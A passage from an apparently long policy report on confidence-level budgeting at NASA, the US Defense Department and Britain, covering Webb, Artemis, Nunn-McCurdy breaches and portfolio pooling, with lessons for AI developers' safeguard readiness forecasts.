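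Several teams also used the analysis to validate an estimate they already had, and set the confidence level to match. NASA had intended them to run the simulation first, find a cost and date with a 70 per cent chance of success, and request those. Managers of the Space Network Ground Segment Sustainment project, an upgrade to NASA's communications system, thought their agreed budget should stay close to an overoptimistic estimate of about $300 million. They had listed the right risks but badly underestimated their size. The project overran by about $346 million and fell 27 months behind.

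A team can raise its JCL by narrowing a few ranges or giving some risks a lower probability, and someone who reads only the final percentage cannot detect this. The officials who approved budgets did not test the models themselves and relied on independent review boards. The technical members of one board spent "a couple of hours" on a model, while those on another spent several days. The software kept no record of changes to the inputs, so reviewers could not tell whether a team had altered its assumptions to get an acceptable result.

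The auditors recommended that the software log every change and that review boards examine the log. NASA accepted their seven other recommendations but rejected this one, although its officials had said that developers could add the feature. The acting head of its evaluation office replied that the boards already prioritised understanding the quality and basis of the final inputs. That was a weak answer, because a team can defend each final input and still have chosen them to reach 70 per cent. NASA also offered to explore other ways of organising and checking the data.

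Even an honest analysis could address only some of the causes of NASA's overruns. The auditors listed 14 common causes and judged that the JCL process had a significant effect on three and some effect on six. It could do little about unstable annual funding, for example. A higher confidence level mainly gives NASA a larger budget to stay within. It does not make a spacecraft cheaper, although a NASA official told Congress in 2007 that budgeting at 70 per cent confidence "will greatly reduce mission costs".

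### Missions with and without a JCL

A NASA cost specialist later tested whether the rule had improved the estimates. Prince (2019), in *The Efficacy of NASA's JCL Policy*, compared 13 missions that had a JCL with 25 that did not. He measured how much each mission's cost and schedule had grown by launch, compared with the project's own estimate at its preliminary design review. He excluded the costs of launch vehicles and post-launch operations.

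| | 13 missions with a JCL | 25 missions without |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth in development cost | 28.0% | 27.5% |
| Median growth in development cost | 20.4% | 17.5% |
| Average growth in development schedule | 29.1% | 27.7% |
| Median growth in development schedule | 18.8% | 21.9% |

Prince found no statistically significant difference in cost or schedule growth between missions with and without a JCL. He found weak evidence that missions with a JCL spent relatively more on early planning and design.

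Another table in the same presentation is more encouraging, with 13 missions finishing an average of 2.7 per cent below the agency baseline commitment. The results differ largely because the main comparison starts from the project's own estimate, while this table starts from the sum that NASA promised after considering the JCL and adding reserves. The choice of missions is not the main reason, since 11 of the 13 also belong to the JCL group.

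Both results can be true. If a team estimates $100 million, NASA commits to $125 million and the mission costs $122 million, the cost is 22 per cent above the team's estimate but about 2 per cent below NASA's commitment. The rule may have worked this way across the agency, raising commitments while teams remained as optimistic as before. That would still help anyone who relied on the commitments. A regulator that needs a safeguard by a certain date is better off if the developer has allowed enough time, even if the engineers' first estimate was wrong.

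There is little evidence for this explanation. Cost growth varied so much between missions that the JCL group's average would have had to be near 6 per cent, about 22 percentage points below the other group's, for Prince's test to show a significant improvement. His study could therefore have missed a useful effect.

Two missions also appear to be misclassified. The Mars Science Laboratory counts as a JCL mission, but Prince measured its 121 per cent cost growth from an estimate made before its JCL. Landsat 8, an Earth observation satellite, is in the group without a JCL, although the Office of Inspector General lists it among the projects that had one. Removing the Mars Science Laboratory and moving Landsat 8 to the JCL group would reduce that group's average cost growth to about 18 per cent and raise the other group's to about 29 per cent. The difference would then favour the rule but would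 still be too small to be statistically significant.

NASA's records also conflict. For the 13 missions in the encouraging table, the agency's science directorate calculated average growth of 4.5 per cent over the original commitments. The project records Prince used in his main comparison give 20.4 per cent for the same missions. Different starting points explain part of the gap, but even the final costs differ. CYGNSS, a group of small satellites that study hurricanes, cost $90 million according to the first table and $127 million according to the directorate. Prince called for more research to reconcile the figures. He concluded that his data did not prove the policy was improving estimates, although anecdotal evidence suggested it forced better management and decisions.

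Repeating the study with newer missions may be difficult. According to NASA's *Policy Documents, Decision Memos, and Corrective Action Plans*, during a transition period covering the 2024 and 2025 financial years, projects could save their milestone data instead of producing the full cost reports that Prince relied on.

### The rule and the results in 2026

NASA has since extended the rule for projects of $1 billion or more. *Joint Cost and Schedule Confidence Level (JCL) Requirements Updates* (2019) requires these projects to produce a first JCL before they begin preliminary design. They must update the main analysis at the critical design review, when engineers check that the detailed design is ready to build. They must update it again if development costs have risen 5 per cent above the commitment by the time assembly begins.

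NASA's (2024) requirements keep these additions and the two original levels. Mission directorates must budget at 70 per cent and provide funding at no less than 50 per cent, unless the responsible official approves something else and records the reasons in a memorandum. When NASA replaces a project's baseline, the team must calculate a new JCL. In July 2026, GAO still described these requirements as NASA's main project management policy.

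GAO reviews NASA's major projects every year, but its totals are a poor test of the rule because they change as projects join and leave the list. Average cost growth was 27.6 per cent in the 2019 review and about 31 per cent in the 2020 review. Total overruns fell from $7.6 billion in 2023 to $4.4 billion in 2024, mainly because two large projects left the list, according to GAO's *NASA Assessments of Major Projects* (2024).

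Data from a longer period avoid some of that distortion. GAO's *NASA* (2025) examined 53 projects that had finished development since 2009 or were close to finishing. Thirty of them kept cost growth below 15 per cent, the point at which NASA must notify Congress. Some of the 53 had set their baselines before the JCL rule existed, so the figure is a better measure of NASA's general record than of the rule's effect.

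The latest review, GAO's *NASA* (2026), covers 18 projects in development. Only three reported new cost overruns during the year, totalling about $501 million, and two reported new delays of one month each. Total overruns against the original baselines were about $4.7 billion, or 16 per cent of the planned development cost. Eleven of the 18 projects had no overrun, although NASA had cancelled, paused or begun to review three of those eleven.

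Projects still in development can make the record look better than it will eventually be, because they rarely report an overrun in their first year, according to GAO. Four projects finished during the latest review. One, a probe that studies the edge of the solar system, launched three months early and about 4 per cent under its development budget. The other three finished 2.8 to 3.8 years after their original dates, with development costs 47 to 64 per cent above the original baselines. Orion, the crew capsule for NASA's Moon missions, was the largest and accounted for almost three-quarters of the total overrun.

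## The Webb telescope and Artemis: confidence levels for single large projects

A 70 per cent confidence level makes most sense for a group of projects, because money left over from one can cover another's overrun. NASA's most expensive projects often don't belong to such a group. In its 2015 audit, the NASA Office of Inspector General gave three examples of these "single-project programs": the James Webb Space Telescope, the Orion crew capsule, and the Space Launch System (SLS), the rocket that carries Orion. It concluded that the usual 50 and 70 per cent levels might not suit them.

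In the earlier example of sixteen $100 million projects, a reserve of $10.5 million each made the group about 98 per cent likely to stay within its total budget. A single such project would need a reserve of about $42 million to be as likely to stay within its own budget. With only $10.5 million, it has a 30 per cent chance of needing more money from outside the project. NASA had limited freedom to provide that money because, the auditors noted, for these programmes it could move at most 5 per cent of one appropriation to another and could not increase the receiving appropriation by more than 10 per cent.

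In 2012, NASA's cost analysts found 70 per cent a sound confidence level in general but thought a different level might suit a programme with only one project. The auditors did not say whether it should be higher or lower, and there is a case for each. A lower level ties up less money in a reserve that no other project can use, which is why Bitten and Hunt's simulated flagship mission did best with a budget at or below the 50 per cent level. A higher level protects people who depend on the project and have no substitute for it.

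### Webb's 66 per cent

Webb is an infrared telescope with a mirror 6.5 metres across and a sunshield the size of a tennis court, both of which had to fold up for launch. Early cost estimates ranged from $1 billion to $3.5 billion. In April 2009 NASA committed to a cost of $4.964 billion and a launch in June 2014. The following year, an independent panel concluded that the budget did not cover the most probable cost with adequate reserves.

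In 2011 NASA replaced that baseline with a cost of $8.835 billion and a launch in October 2018, adding 78 per cent to the cost and 52 months to the schedule. According to GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2012), NASA reported a joint confidence level of 66 per cent for the new commitment, slightly below its normal standard.

For five years the project appeared to be keeping to the new baseline. In December 2016, GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2016) described it as on track for October 2018 and within budget, with six months of schedule reserve. NASA then delayed the launch three times between September 2017 and June 2018. It first moved the date to no later than June 2019 because, according to GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2018), components were taking longer to integrate than planned. After the third delay, the date was March 2021 and the cost had risen to $9.7 billion.

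When NASA set the March 2021 launch date, it did not calculate a confidence level, and its policy did not require one. GAO recommended an analysis in March 2019, and NASA completed it that October. By then the project estimated only a 12 per cent chance of launching by March 2021, according to GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2020).

Webb launched on 25 December 2021, more than three years after the date in its second baseline. It cost NASA about $9.7 billion, roughly 10 per cent more than the 2011 commitment and nearly twice the 2009 one. When GAO described the project as on track in December 2016, launch was scheduled for 22 months later, but it took 60 months.

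### What the 2011 model left out

Much of the later delay arose in integration and testing, when engineers join finished parts and test them together. The 2011 model included this work, and GAO warned in 2012 that problems commonly appear at this stage. GAO expected Webb to have at most seven of its 14 months of reserve left for the last three of five rounds of integration and testing. One round included a test near absolute zero that took about three months. If a fault interrupted the test, engineers would have to warm the chamber slowly, repair the hardware and start again, which could easily use up that round's three months of reserve.

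The model's schedule was too coarse to represent such events well. Some tasks lasted 1,000 days or more, and the critical path (the chain of tasks that determines the finishing date) consisted of six general support activities, each 2,238 days long. The NASA Office of Inspector General found that the team had worked from a contractor's intermediate schedule because the project's master schedule was not available. The software also did not recognise some of the risks staff had entered, so it left them out of the simulation.

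The model probably also underestimated the cost of delay. NASA estimated that 13 months of schedule reserve would cost $121 million, while GAO calculated $204 million from the main contractor's actual costs. Project officials replied that they had enough money in other reserves, and an independent assessment came within 2 per cent of their total cost estimate. The cost estimate did prove more accurate than the schedule, although the $8.8 billion included money that NASA had already spent by 2011.

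GAO could not tell which risks had been applied to which tasks in the model, so outsiders cannot check whether the model allowed for a specific later fault. In April 2018, for example, hardware came loose from the sunshield's cover during a test. NASA allowed 5.5 months for the problem in its new schedule, according to GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2019). A year later, problems with two components for sending data to Earth used up much of the remaining reserve.

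A team can allow for faults like the loose hardware by looking at how long earlier missions spent fixing problems in testing, even though nobody in 2011 could have predicted that specific fault. The fault therefore counts against the model's ranges, even if it was missing from the list of risks. By contrast, no reasonable model from 2011 would have included the coronavirus pandemic, which slowed work in 2020.

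The team's most avoidable mistake was not updating the model as conditions changed. In 2012 GAO recommended a new analysis with a more detailed schedule. NASA agreed in principle but relied on its other monitoring tools. Meanwhile, the cryocooler, which chills one of Webb's instruments, used a disproportionate share of the reserves. In *NASA Acquisition Management* (2015), GAO criticised the project for keeping an outdated confidence level. GAO later said an update might have exposed the problems sooner, according to the news report *NASA's James Webb Space Telescope Could Face More Delays and Cost Overruns*. The 12 per cent estimate supports that view, because it came 17 months before the March 2021 launch date, which NASA missed.

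### The rocket and the crew capsule

SLS and Orion are part of Artemis, NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon. After a JCL analysis of each, NASA committed in 2014 to a launch date for SLS and in 2015 to a date for Orion's first crewed flight. GAO's *Lunar Landing Plans Are Progressing but Challenges Remain* records that SLS first flew in November 2022 on Artemis I, an uncrewed test flight. Orion carried astronauts around the Moon on Artemis II in April 2026.

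| Project | Commitment made | Committed date | Actual date | Time taken compared with plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webb, second baseline | September 2011 | October 2018 | December 2021 | 45% longer |
| SLS | August 2014 | November 2018 | November 2022 | 94% longer |
| Orion | September 2015 | April 2023 | April 2026 | 40% longer |

Orion's development also cost about $3.5 billion more than its baseline of $6.8 billion. A pool of reserves from ordinary science missions could not easily absorb an overrun of that size. Similarly, in 2014 GAO left Webb out of its averages for NASA's projects because Webb's growth would have hidden any change in the others. Without Webb, average cost growth was 3 per cent and the average delay was less than three months.

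The flight dates overstate how late each system was, because Artemis I needed a rocket, a capsule and a launch site, and a delay to any one of them would have held back the other two. Funding was also a problem. In 2014 GAO reported a high risk that SLS could not meet its requirements with the money available, and setting a confidence level does little to reduce that risk.

Analysing each system separately also doesn't show when all of them will be ready together, which matters most to the crew. In September 2022 GAO found that NASA had not analysed the schedule risk for Artemis II as a whole. NASA did that analysis a year later, five months after Orion's committed date had passed. Officials told GAO that the results gave them more realistic launch dates.

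### Two dates for the lunar lander

Astronauts need a separate lander to reach the Moon's surface, and NASA chose SpaceX's Starship for the first landing. In December 2023 the agency set the lander's baseline cost at $4.9 billion and scheduled a review in lunar orbit for February 2028 to confirm that the lander was ready for its crew. The joint confidence level for this cost and date was 70 per cent.

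At the time, NASA was publicly planning to land in December 2025, more than two years before the lander's 70 per cent date. The month before, GAO's *NASA Artemis Programs* (2023) had judged a 2025 landing unlikely. In January 2024 NASA moved the landing to September 2026, still 17 months before its own 70 per cent date.

NASA did not widely publicise the 70 per cent date, which became better known when GAO mentioned it in a report that June. When SpaceNews asked about the gap, NASA confirmed the figures, said the landing remained on schedule for September 2026, and called the 70 per cent level "a conservative approach that assumes broad risk realization".

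An agency can reasonably work towards an early date while committing to a later one, as NASA does in its management agreements. But "conservative" overstates the caution of a commitment date that NASA expected to have a 30 per cent chance of missing, and the agency published no probability for the earlier date of September 2026. The lognormal model from the worked example can provide a rough estimate. If the lander's schedule had the same proportional uncertainty as the safeguard in that example, the lander had about a 22 per cent chance of being ready by September 2026. The chance of a landing by then was lower still, because the mission also needed SLS, Orion and new spacesuits.

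The public date has since moved towards the 70 per cent date. Payload's *US moon landers face risks from fire mass and prop transfer* pointed out that by 2025 NASA expected to land in 2027, though it had scheduled the lander's readiness review for 2028. In February 2026 NASA turned Artemis III into a rehearsal in Earth orbit and moved the first landing to Artemis IV, planned for early 2028. In June 2024 an official had played down reports of a similar rehearsal.

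September 2026 passed without a landing. That month NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, told staff that Artemis III was about three months behind schedule and that summer 2027 was the "best-case scenario" (Sauers, 2026, *Artemis III delays could threaten landing on the moon in 2028*). The mission, a rehearsal for the landing, still had no firm launch date in late October (Wall, 2026, *NASA lays out plan for Artemis 3 moon-lander test flight*). NASA still aimed to land in 2028 but would wait for test results before choosing between SpaceX's lander and Blue Origin's (CBS News, 2026, *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing*).

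The 70 per cent estimate was a better guide than either early landing date, but it may have been optimistic too. By July 2026 SpaceX was more than a year behind its original schedule for several key events, according to GAO. It had not shown that it could transfer fuel between spacecraft in orbit, which its plan for reaching the Moon requires. NASA was also reviewing the lander's cost and schedule because the mission had changed. If NASA sets a new baseline before February 2028, the original estimate can't be properly tested.

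### What a single miss can show

When a project misses a date set with 70 per cent confidence, the miss is evidence that the estimate was overconfident, but not proof, since three in ten such projects should miss. Suppose an outsider thinks a team's 70 per cent claims are equally likely to be accurate or to come from a team that succeeds only 30 per cent of the time. A miss has a probability of 30 per cent if the claims are accurate and 70 per cent if the team is overconfident. After one miss, the outsider should raise the probability of overconfidence from 50 to 70 per cent.

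The size of the miss can provide more evidence, but only if the team has published more than one point on its curve. If Webb's 66 per cent applied to the schedule alone and the time remaining was lognormal, the single figure that NASA reported would fit a 2011 model with a P90 launch date of either February 2020 or September 2021. With the earlier date, the model would have given only about a 1 per cent chance of a launch as late as December 2021, and the result would badly discredit it. With the later date, the chance would have been about 9 per cent, and the result would be merely unlucky.

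Several misses together are stronger evidence than one. The auditors named Webb, SLS and Orion as special cases in 2015, three years before the first of the committed dates, and all three projects missed their dates. If NASA set the SLS and Orion dates at its normal 70 per cent level and the outcomes were independent, the chance of three misses was about 3 per cent. But SLS and Orion needed each other to fly, so their outcomes were not independent. If those two could only succeed or fail together, the chance was about 10 per cent. Even that is low enough to suggest that NASA was overconfident about its largest projects, though three cases cannot show by how much.

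The causes of Webb's delays help to separate bad luck from bad estimating. A delay from the pandemic is almost no evidence of the quality of Webb's 2011 analysis. The dropped risks and the 2,238-day tasks, however, were faults in the analysis, and GAO had found them six years before the launch was due. They would have been good reasons to distrust the 66 per cent confidence level even if Webb had launched on time.

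Each readiness probability likewise gets a single test, when a developer's models first cross the capability threshold. If a developer claims 90 per cent and the safeguard is late, the outsider in the example above should raise the probability of overconfidence from 50 to about 88 per cent. A higher claim is easier to discredit with one failure. But outsiders would need the developer's full range of forecast dates and its list of risks, both from before the threshold was crossed, to judge how late the safeguard was by the developer's own reckoning and whether the developer had considered the cause.

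## The US Defense Department and the 80 per cent estimate

The US Defense Department had 109 major weapons programmes under way at the start of 2017. NASA has far fewer large projects, so the department can more easily cover one programme's overrun with another's savings. In 2003 and 2006, two review panels urged the department to budget at 80 per cent confidence, ten percentage points above NASA's level. Congress put the figure into law in a weak form in 2009 and removed it less than two years later. The argument was almost entirely about money, so the 80 per cent applies only to a programme's cost, while NASA's joint confidence level covers both cost and schedule.

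### Two panels ask for 80 per cent

The first panel studied military and intelligence satellites. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *Acquisition of National Security Space Programs* (2003), was produced by a task force chaired by Thomas Young. It found that when contracts began, the costs of most programmes could already be predicted to grow by 50 to 100 per cent. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, had a policy of budgeting at the 50 per cent confidence level, and the Air Force did the same in practice. Contractors bid at around the 20 per cent level to win the work.

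Competition made this worse. In recent contests for space systems, the company already doing the work had lost more than 90 per cent of the time. The task force explained that a newcomer is not burdened by the actual costs of an existing programme and can be far more optimistic about the next one. In many cases the government then cut its budget to match the winning bid.

The task force gave the example of a programme with an 80 per cent cost of $5 billion, a 50 per cent cost of $3.75 billion and a typical bid of $2.5 billion. An agency that budgeted at the 50 per cent level would need a third more money to reach the 80 per cent cost, and one that budgeted at the bid would have to double its budget. The task force recommended budgeting the full $5 billion and holding 20 to 25 per cent of it as a reserve that managers could not spend on new requirements. That would leave $3.75 billion to $4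 billion for the working plan, which is close to the 50 per cent cost. NASA later divided its budgets between two levels in a similar way.

The theoretical case for 80 per cent was muddled. The task force called it the "most probable" cost because space programmes are more likely to overrun than underrun. But when costs are skewed towards overruns, the most probable cost is usually below the 50 per cent level. The three costs in the example are evenly spaced, so they show no skew. The task force's own findings supported a better argument. If programmes budgeted at 50 per cent regularly cost one and a half times their budget, the estimates were too low, and asking for a nominal 80 per cent was a crude way to correct them.

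A higher confidence level could not correct for every cause of cost growth. For SBIRS High, a system of missile-warning satellites, the contractor bid $1.6 billion and the government awarded the contract at $2.1 billion. The cost then roughly tripled, partly because the government added requirements after the award. Estimators can allow for difficulties in building what the customer has ordered, but they can't easily allow for requirements the customer adds later.

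The task force also said that experienced managers with no reserve let the schedule slip, and that many programmes were more than a year late. If the date cannot move, managers take more technical risk instead, in small steps that can add up to an unacceptable chance of failure. An AI developer with a fixed launch date could do the same by testing a safeguard less thoroughly, and would then declare it ready on time even though it may not work.

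Fifteen months later the task force reviewed progress and found that poor budgeting still plagued the Air Force's space programmes, according to FlightGlobal's *Task force slams inefficient budgeting, poor decisions and lack of co-ordination*.

The second panel looked at all weapons. Its *Defense Acquisition Performance Assessment Report* (Kadish, Abbott and colleagues, 2006) defined a "high confidence" programme as one with an 80 per cent chance of completing development at or below its estimated cost. The panel wanted the department to set baselines at that level and fund programmes from a separate, protected account with its own management reserve. Otherwise, it argued, officials would keep stretching out programmes to cover each year's budget shortfall, which would raise their total cost.

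The panel proposed that a programme should deliver something useful within six years of its first formal approval, even if it fell short of full performance. Managers could postpone any requirement outside a short list of essential ones. This approach fixes the date and lets the content vary, whereas planners using a confidence level fix the content and estimate how long it will take. For an AI safeguard, the panel's approach would work only if the developer had decided beforehand which parts were essential.

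### What Congress enacted, and what remains

Senator Carl Levin, a sponsor of the 2009 reform, blamed optimistic estimates on incentives. Contractors and programme offices know that a cheap, revolutionary weapon is more likely to be approved, so Congress was getting its information from "people who have a vested interest in overpromising". The *Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of 2009* therefore created a Director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE), whose office estimates the cost of major programmes independently of the services that want them.

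The Act required the CAPE director and the head of the military department concerned to disclose the confidence level behind a cost estimate and their reasons for choosing it. If the level was below 80 per cent, they also had to justify that. The disclosure went into the papers approving the estimate and into the programme's next regular report to Congress. The Act did not require anyone to budget at 80 per cent, so officials could comply with a budget at 50 per cent if they explained why.

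Congress has since rewritten the rule twice.

| Date | What officials had to provide |
|---|---|
| May 2009 | The confidence level and the reasons for it, with a justification if it was below 80 per cent |
| January 2011 | The confidence level and the reasons for it, at a level giving "a high degree of confidence" that the budget would not need significant adjustment |
| December 2016 | A discussion of risks, their possible effect on cost and ways to reduce them, with no confidence level |

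The version in the U.S. Code (2011) looks stricter in one respect, because officials now had to choose a level that gave high confidence as well as disclose it. But the Senate Armed Services Committee had said in its report that "a high degree of confidence" meant at least 50 per cent, or more if the uncertainty was wide, although few people would describe an even chance that way. The contracting website Wifcon reproduces the committee's explanation in *Cost Estimates for Program Baselines and Contract Negotiations*.

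The committee's main concern was contracts. Some officials had argued that if the department budgeted well above the contractor's predicted cost, it should negotiate the contract on that basis too. The committee objected that this would lock in the worst case and leave the contractor no incentive to do better. The 2011 amendment therefore prohibited negotiators from using budget estimates and required them to work from a reasonable expectation of successful performance. Any money left between the two figures stayed available to the programme for cost increases, extra units or work to reduce risk. Officials could move it elsewhere only if a new estimate, made with CAPE's agreement, showed that the programme did not need it.

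This division is sensible and doesn't require a low confidence level. Congress could have kept the 80 per cent test for budgets while banning its use in negotiations.

The 2016 amendment removed the duty to state a confidence level. CAPE reported afterwards that Congress had removed the confidence requirements, but the U.S. Code still requires officials to provide a "high degree of confidence" and to base estimates on historical costs where practicable. The rule appears to have survived the acquisition reforms of 2025 and 2026, since an unofficial copy of the U.S. Code's *Title 10, Armed Forces*, updated on 21 August 2026, still contains it.

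### The levels officials used

The disclosure rule produced few useful numbers. CAPE explained in its *FY 2016 Annual Report on Cost Assessment Activities* (2017) that it met the requirement by basing estimates on historical costs and on "conservative assumptions" consistent with what contractors and the government had achieved on successful programmes. It gave no percentage, but elsewhere in the report it described the department's budgets as "most-likely costs", which suggests a level much nearer 50 per cent than 80.

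Individual programme reports to Congress from those years support this. Many carried a stock statement that precise confidence levels were difficult to calculate and that the estimate was about equally likely to prove too low or too high, which amounts to a 50 per cent confidence level. Because so many reports carried the same statement, readers could not use it to tell a risky programme from a safe one.

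CAPE nevertheless reported fewer cost and schedule breaches since 2009 and less cost growth, and it attributed much of the improvement to better data. The gap between its estimates and those of the military services had also narrowed significantly. A narrower gap is weak evidence of accuracy, because two teams working from the same database can agree and both be wrong. But if costs did become more predictable, independent estimators with good records probably contributed more than a percentage that the office never published. Congress has kept that part of the reform, and under the U.S. Code officials still cannot approve a major programme for full development or production without considering an independent estimate of its whole-life cost.

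### What 80 per cent costs across a portfolio

Professional cost estimators were among the critics of the 80 per cent level. In *The Percentile Problem*, Kevin Cincotta objected that, under certain assumptions, an agency that budgets every programme at 80 per cent ends up with a total budget at roughly the 98 per cent level. The agency therefore sets aside far more than it needs for an 80 per cent chance of covering its total costs, and cannot spend the excess on anything else.

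The task force's satellite programme illustrates this. Suppose the department runs six such programmes with normally distributed costs, each with a 50 per cent cost of $3.75 billion and an 80 per cent cost of $5 billion. Budgeting each at 80 per cent takes $30 billion, although the expected total is $22.5 billion. If the six costs are independent, they pool as in the earlier example of sixteen NASA projects, and the total has a 98 per cent chance of staying below $30 billion.

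For an 80 per cent chance of covering the total, the department would need only about $25.6 billion. That would fund each programme at roughly $4.3 billion, a confidence level of 63 per cent. Or it could keep the $30 billion, start a seventh programme and still have an 83 per cent chance of staying within budget. Critics who say that high confidence means fewer weapons are referring to this seventh programme.

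The saving shrinks if the programmes tend to overrun together.

| Correlation between any two programmes' costs | Chance that $30 billion covers all six | Budget for an 80 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | $25.6 billion |
| 0.3 | 90% | $27.3 billion |
| 1 | 80% | $30.0 billion |

Cincotta accepts that most programmes' costs are not independent, but he recommends assuming independence when nobody knows how they are related, because this presupposes neither a positive nor a negative correlation. However, defence programmes share contractors, inflation and annual budget fights, which all tend to push costs in the same direction, so a planner who assumes independence will probably hold too little money in reserve.

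Garcia (2011), in *Budgeting to the Mean*, argued that decisions to pay for a programme should instead rest on its expected cost after allowing for risk, and that moving to a higher confidence level does not ensure that the estimate captures all the relevant uncertainty. Using expected costs also has a practical advantage, because the expected cost of six programmes is the sum of their six expected costs, whatever the correlation, while six 80 per cent costs do not normally add up to the 80 per cent cost of the total. If the satellite programme's costs were lognormal instead of normal, with the same 50 and 80 per cent figures, its expected cost would be about $4 billion, which is at the 57 per cent confidence level.

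Another objection is that managers spend the money they hold, the same concern that led NASA to divide its reserves. CAPE did not want its estimates to become "a self-fulfilling prophecy", so the department required managers to draw up a second, lower "should cost" estimate and look for savings below the budget. The rule suggests that officials took the danger seriously, but it does not show how much money programmes had wasted in this way.

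All these calculations assume that the estimates are sound, which the two review panels had good reason to doubt. Suppose the estimators of the six satellite programmes were too optimistic, and the true 50 per cent cost of each was $5 billion. The $30 billion that seemed extravagant would then have only an even chance of covering the total. *More Trouble with Estimating at the 80th Percentile*, a presentation on the 2009 Act, likewise describes the goal of fewer underfunded programmes as commendable but says that planning at 80 per cent was unlikely to achieve it. An agency has to know how far off its past estimates were before it can tell whether 80 per cent is too high or too low.

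Pooling also works only if officials can move money quickly, and NASA had little freedom to do this for Webb, SLS and Orion. If every programme were at the 63 per cent level, more than a third would need such a transfer.

### Cancellation after large cost growth

Since the early 1980s, Congress has had a separate rule, known as Nunn-McCurdy, for programmes that go badly over budget. It applies to the cost of each unit, such as one aircraft or missile. Growth of 15 per cent over the current baseline or 30 per cent over the original one is a "significant" breach, which the department must report. Growth of 25 per cent over the current baseline or 50 per cent over the original is a "critical" breach, and puts the programme at risk of cancellation.

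A 2006 law introduced the test against the original baseline. Before that, the department could avoid a breach by raising the baseline. Suppose an aircraft had an original estimate of $100 million, the department raised the baseline to $140 million, and the cost then reached $155 million. The cost would be only 11 per cent above the current baseline but 55 per cent above the original, which is now a critical breach. A similar test against the original date would be useful for AI safeguards, because a developer could otherwise replace a missed date with a later one and report that it was on schedule.

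Since 2009 the law has presumed that the department will terminate a programme after a critical breach. To keep it, the Secretary of Defense must certify that it is essential to national security, that no cheaper alternative would provide an acceptable capability, and that CAPE considers the new estimate reasonable. The Secretary must also certify that the programme deserves priority over others that will lose funding to pay for it, and that its managers can control further cost growth.

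The Congressional Research Service counted 22 critical and 12 significant breaches between 2007 and 2013, with seven critical breaches in 2009 alone. After a critical breach, the department usually certified the programme and restructured it. Cancellations were uncommon, but they included the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter in 2008 and the Ground Mobile Radio, a family of vehicle radios, in 2011. The Joint Precision Approach and Landing System, which guides aircraft onto ships, lost its 2008 development approval after a critical breach in 2014 and regained it in June 2016 in a revised form.

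The largest recent case is Sentinel, the missile that will replace the silo-based Minuteman III. In January 2024 the Air Force told Congress that the cost per missile had grown by at least 37 per cent since the 2020 baseline, well above the threshold for a critical breach. After a review, the department announced in July that a modified programme would cost $140.9 billion, 81 per cent more than the 2020 estimate of about $78 billion, and would run several years late. Officials attributed most of the growth to the launch facilities and command centres, not the missile itself.

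The department certified Sentinel anyway, concluding that there was no cheaper acceptable alternative, but it withdrew the 2020 development approval and told the Air Force to restructure the programme. The decision was unsurprising, since land-based missiles are one of the three parts of the US nuclear force. Because certification depends on whether a programme is essential, the presumption of cancellation is weakest for the programmes the department most wants to keep. A rule that let an AI developer continue past a missed safeguard by declaring its model essential would have the same weakness.

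An 80 per cent budget would not have prevented the breach. If the 2020 estimate was at the 50 per cent level and its uncertainty was as wide as in the task force's satellite example, an 80 per cent budget would have been about $104 billion, still $37 billion short. A lack of independent advice was not the problem either, since CAPE had been estimating the programme's cost since at least August 2016, when Sentinel was called the Ground Based Strategic Deterrent.

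### A threshold set by an adversary

Confidence levels and Nunn-McCurdy both measure a programme against its own plan. The department also has a procedure that measures a programme against something outside the programme's control. This procedure is the closest defence counterpart to having a safeguard ready before a capability threshold.

A critical intelligence parameter is a level of adversary capability that, if exceeded, could seriously reduce a weapon's effectiveness or its chance of surviving. It might be the range of a missile, the thickness of a tank's armour or the sensitivity of a radar. The programme's staff choose the parameters with intelligence analysts, who then monitor the adversary. If the analysts conclude that the adversary has passed or will pass the level, they report a breach and the department reviews the programme.

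For example, engineers might design an aircraft to launch its weapons from 250 kilometres away because enemy air-defence missiles reach only 200. The programme makes 200 kilometres a critical intelligence parameter. If analysts then find that a new missile can reach 260, the reviewers have to decide whether to give the aircraft a longer-range weapon, change its tactics, accept more losses or stop buying it.

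In the terms used for AI safeguards, T_c is the time until the adversary fields the longer-range missile, and T_s is the time until the department can counter it. Like Google DeepMind's alert threshold, the parameter triggers a review but does not guarantee lead time. If the department needs four years to develop a new weapon and the adversary's missile is already in service, the review comes four years too late. A programme can reduce that delay by setting the parameter well below the level at which its weapon stops working, or by asking analysts to forecast the breach.

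The comparison with AI is closest when the threshold depends on a rival's model. A developer can test its own models, but it has to infer the abilities of a competitor's unreleased model from incomplete evidence, as an intelligence analyst does with a foreign missile. Adversaries also conceal their weapons, so analysts may report a breach long after it happened.

Very little of the procedure's record is public. The parameters for important weapons are generally secret, because an adversary could use a list of them to decide what to build. The department does not regularly publish how many breaches occurred, how much warning analysts gave, or what each programme changed in response. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how often a countermeasure was ready before the threat arrived, the only statistic from this procedure that would bear directly on a readiness probability.

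## Britain and Norway: approving projects at two confidence levels

The American dispute over 80 per cent arose partly because officials wanted one figure to be both a safe budget and a manager's target. Britain and Norway have dealt with this problem by approving large projects at two levels. The manager works to a target near the P50 and needs someone else's permission to exceed a higher ceiling. NASA's 50 and 70 per cent levels follow the same principle, but the British and Norwegian ceilings were meant to be safer, at up to 90 per cent and about 85 per cent respectively.

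The same division could apply to time. In the worked example of an AI safeguard, the P50 is 12 months and the P85 is just under 17. Engineers would plan to finish in month 12, and only the board could extend the work towards month 17.

Two levels are also easier to check than one. If the target is a true P50 and the ceiling a true P90, half of all projects should exceed the target and a tenth should exceed the ceiling, so one in five of the projects that exceed the target should also exceed the ceiling.

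### How Britain set its ceilings

Britain's Ministry of Defence introduced the two levels in 1999 as part of a reform called Smart Acquisition. At its main investment decision, known as Main Gate, each project had a budgeted estimate and a "highest acceptable" estimate for both cost and in-service date. The ministry planned its spending on the budgeted figures. According to the National Audit Office's *Major Projects Report 2005* (2005), a team that had exceeded a "highest acceptable" estimate, or was likely to, needed new approval from the ministry's Investment Approvals Board.

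The ministry also tried to improve the estimates. In a written answer in Hansard (2003), the minister Adam Ingram said the ministry had approved three-point estimates for time and cost. It also scored each team's handling of risk from level 1, "naive", to level 4, "natural". From March 2004 it expected high-value projects to reach level 3 before Main Gate.

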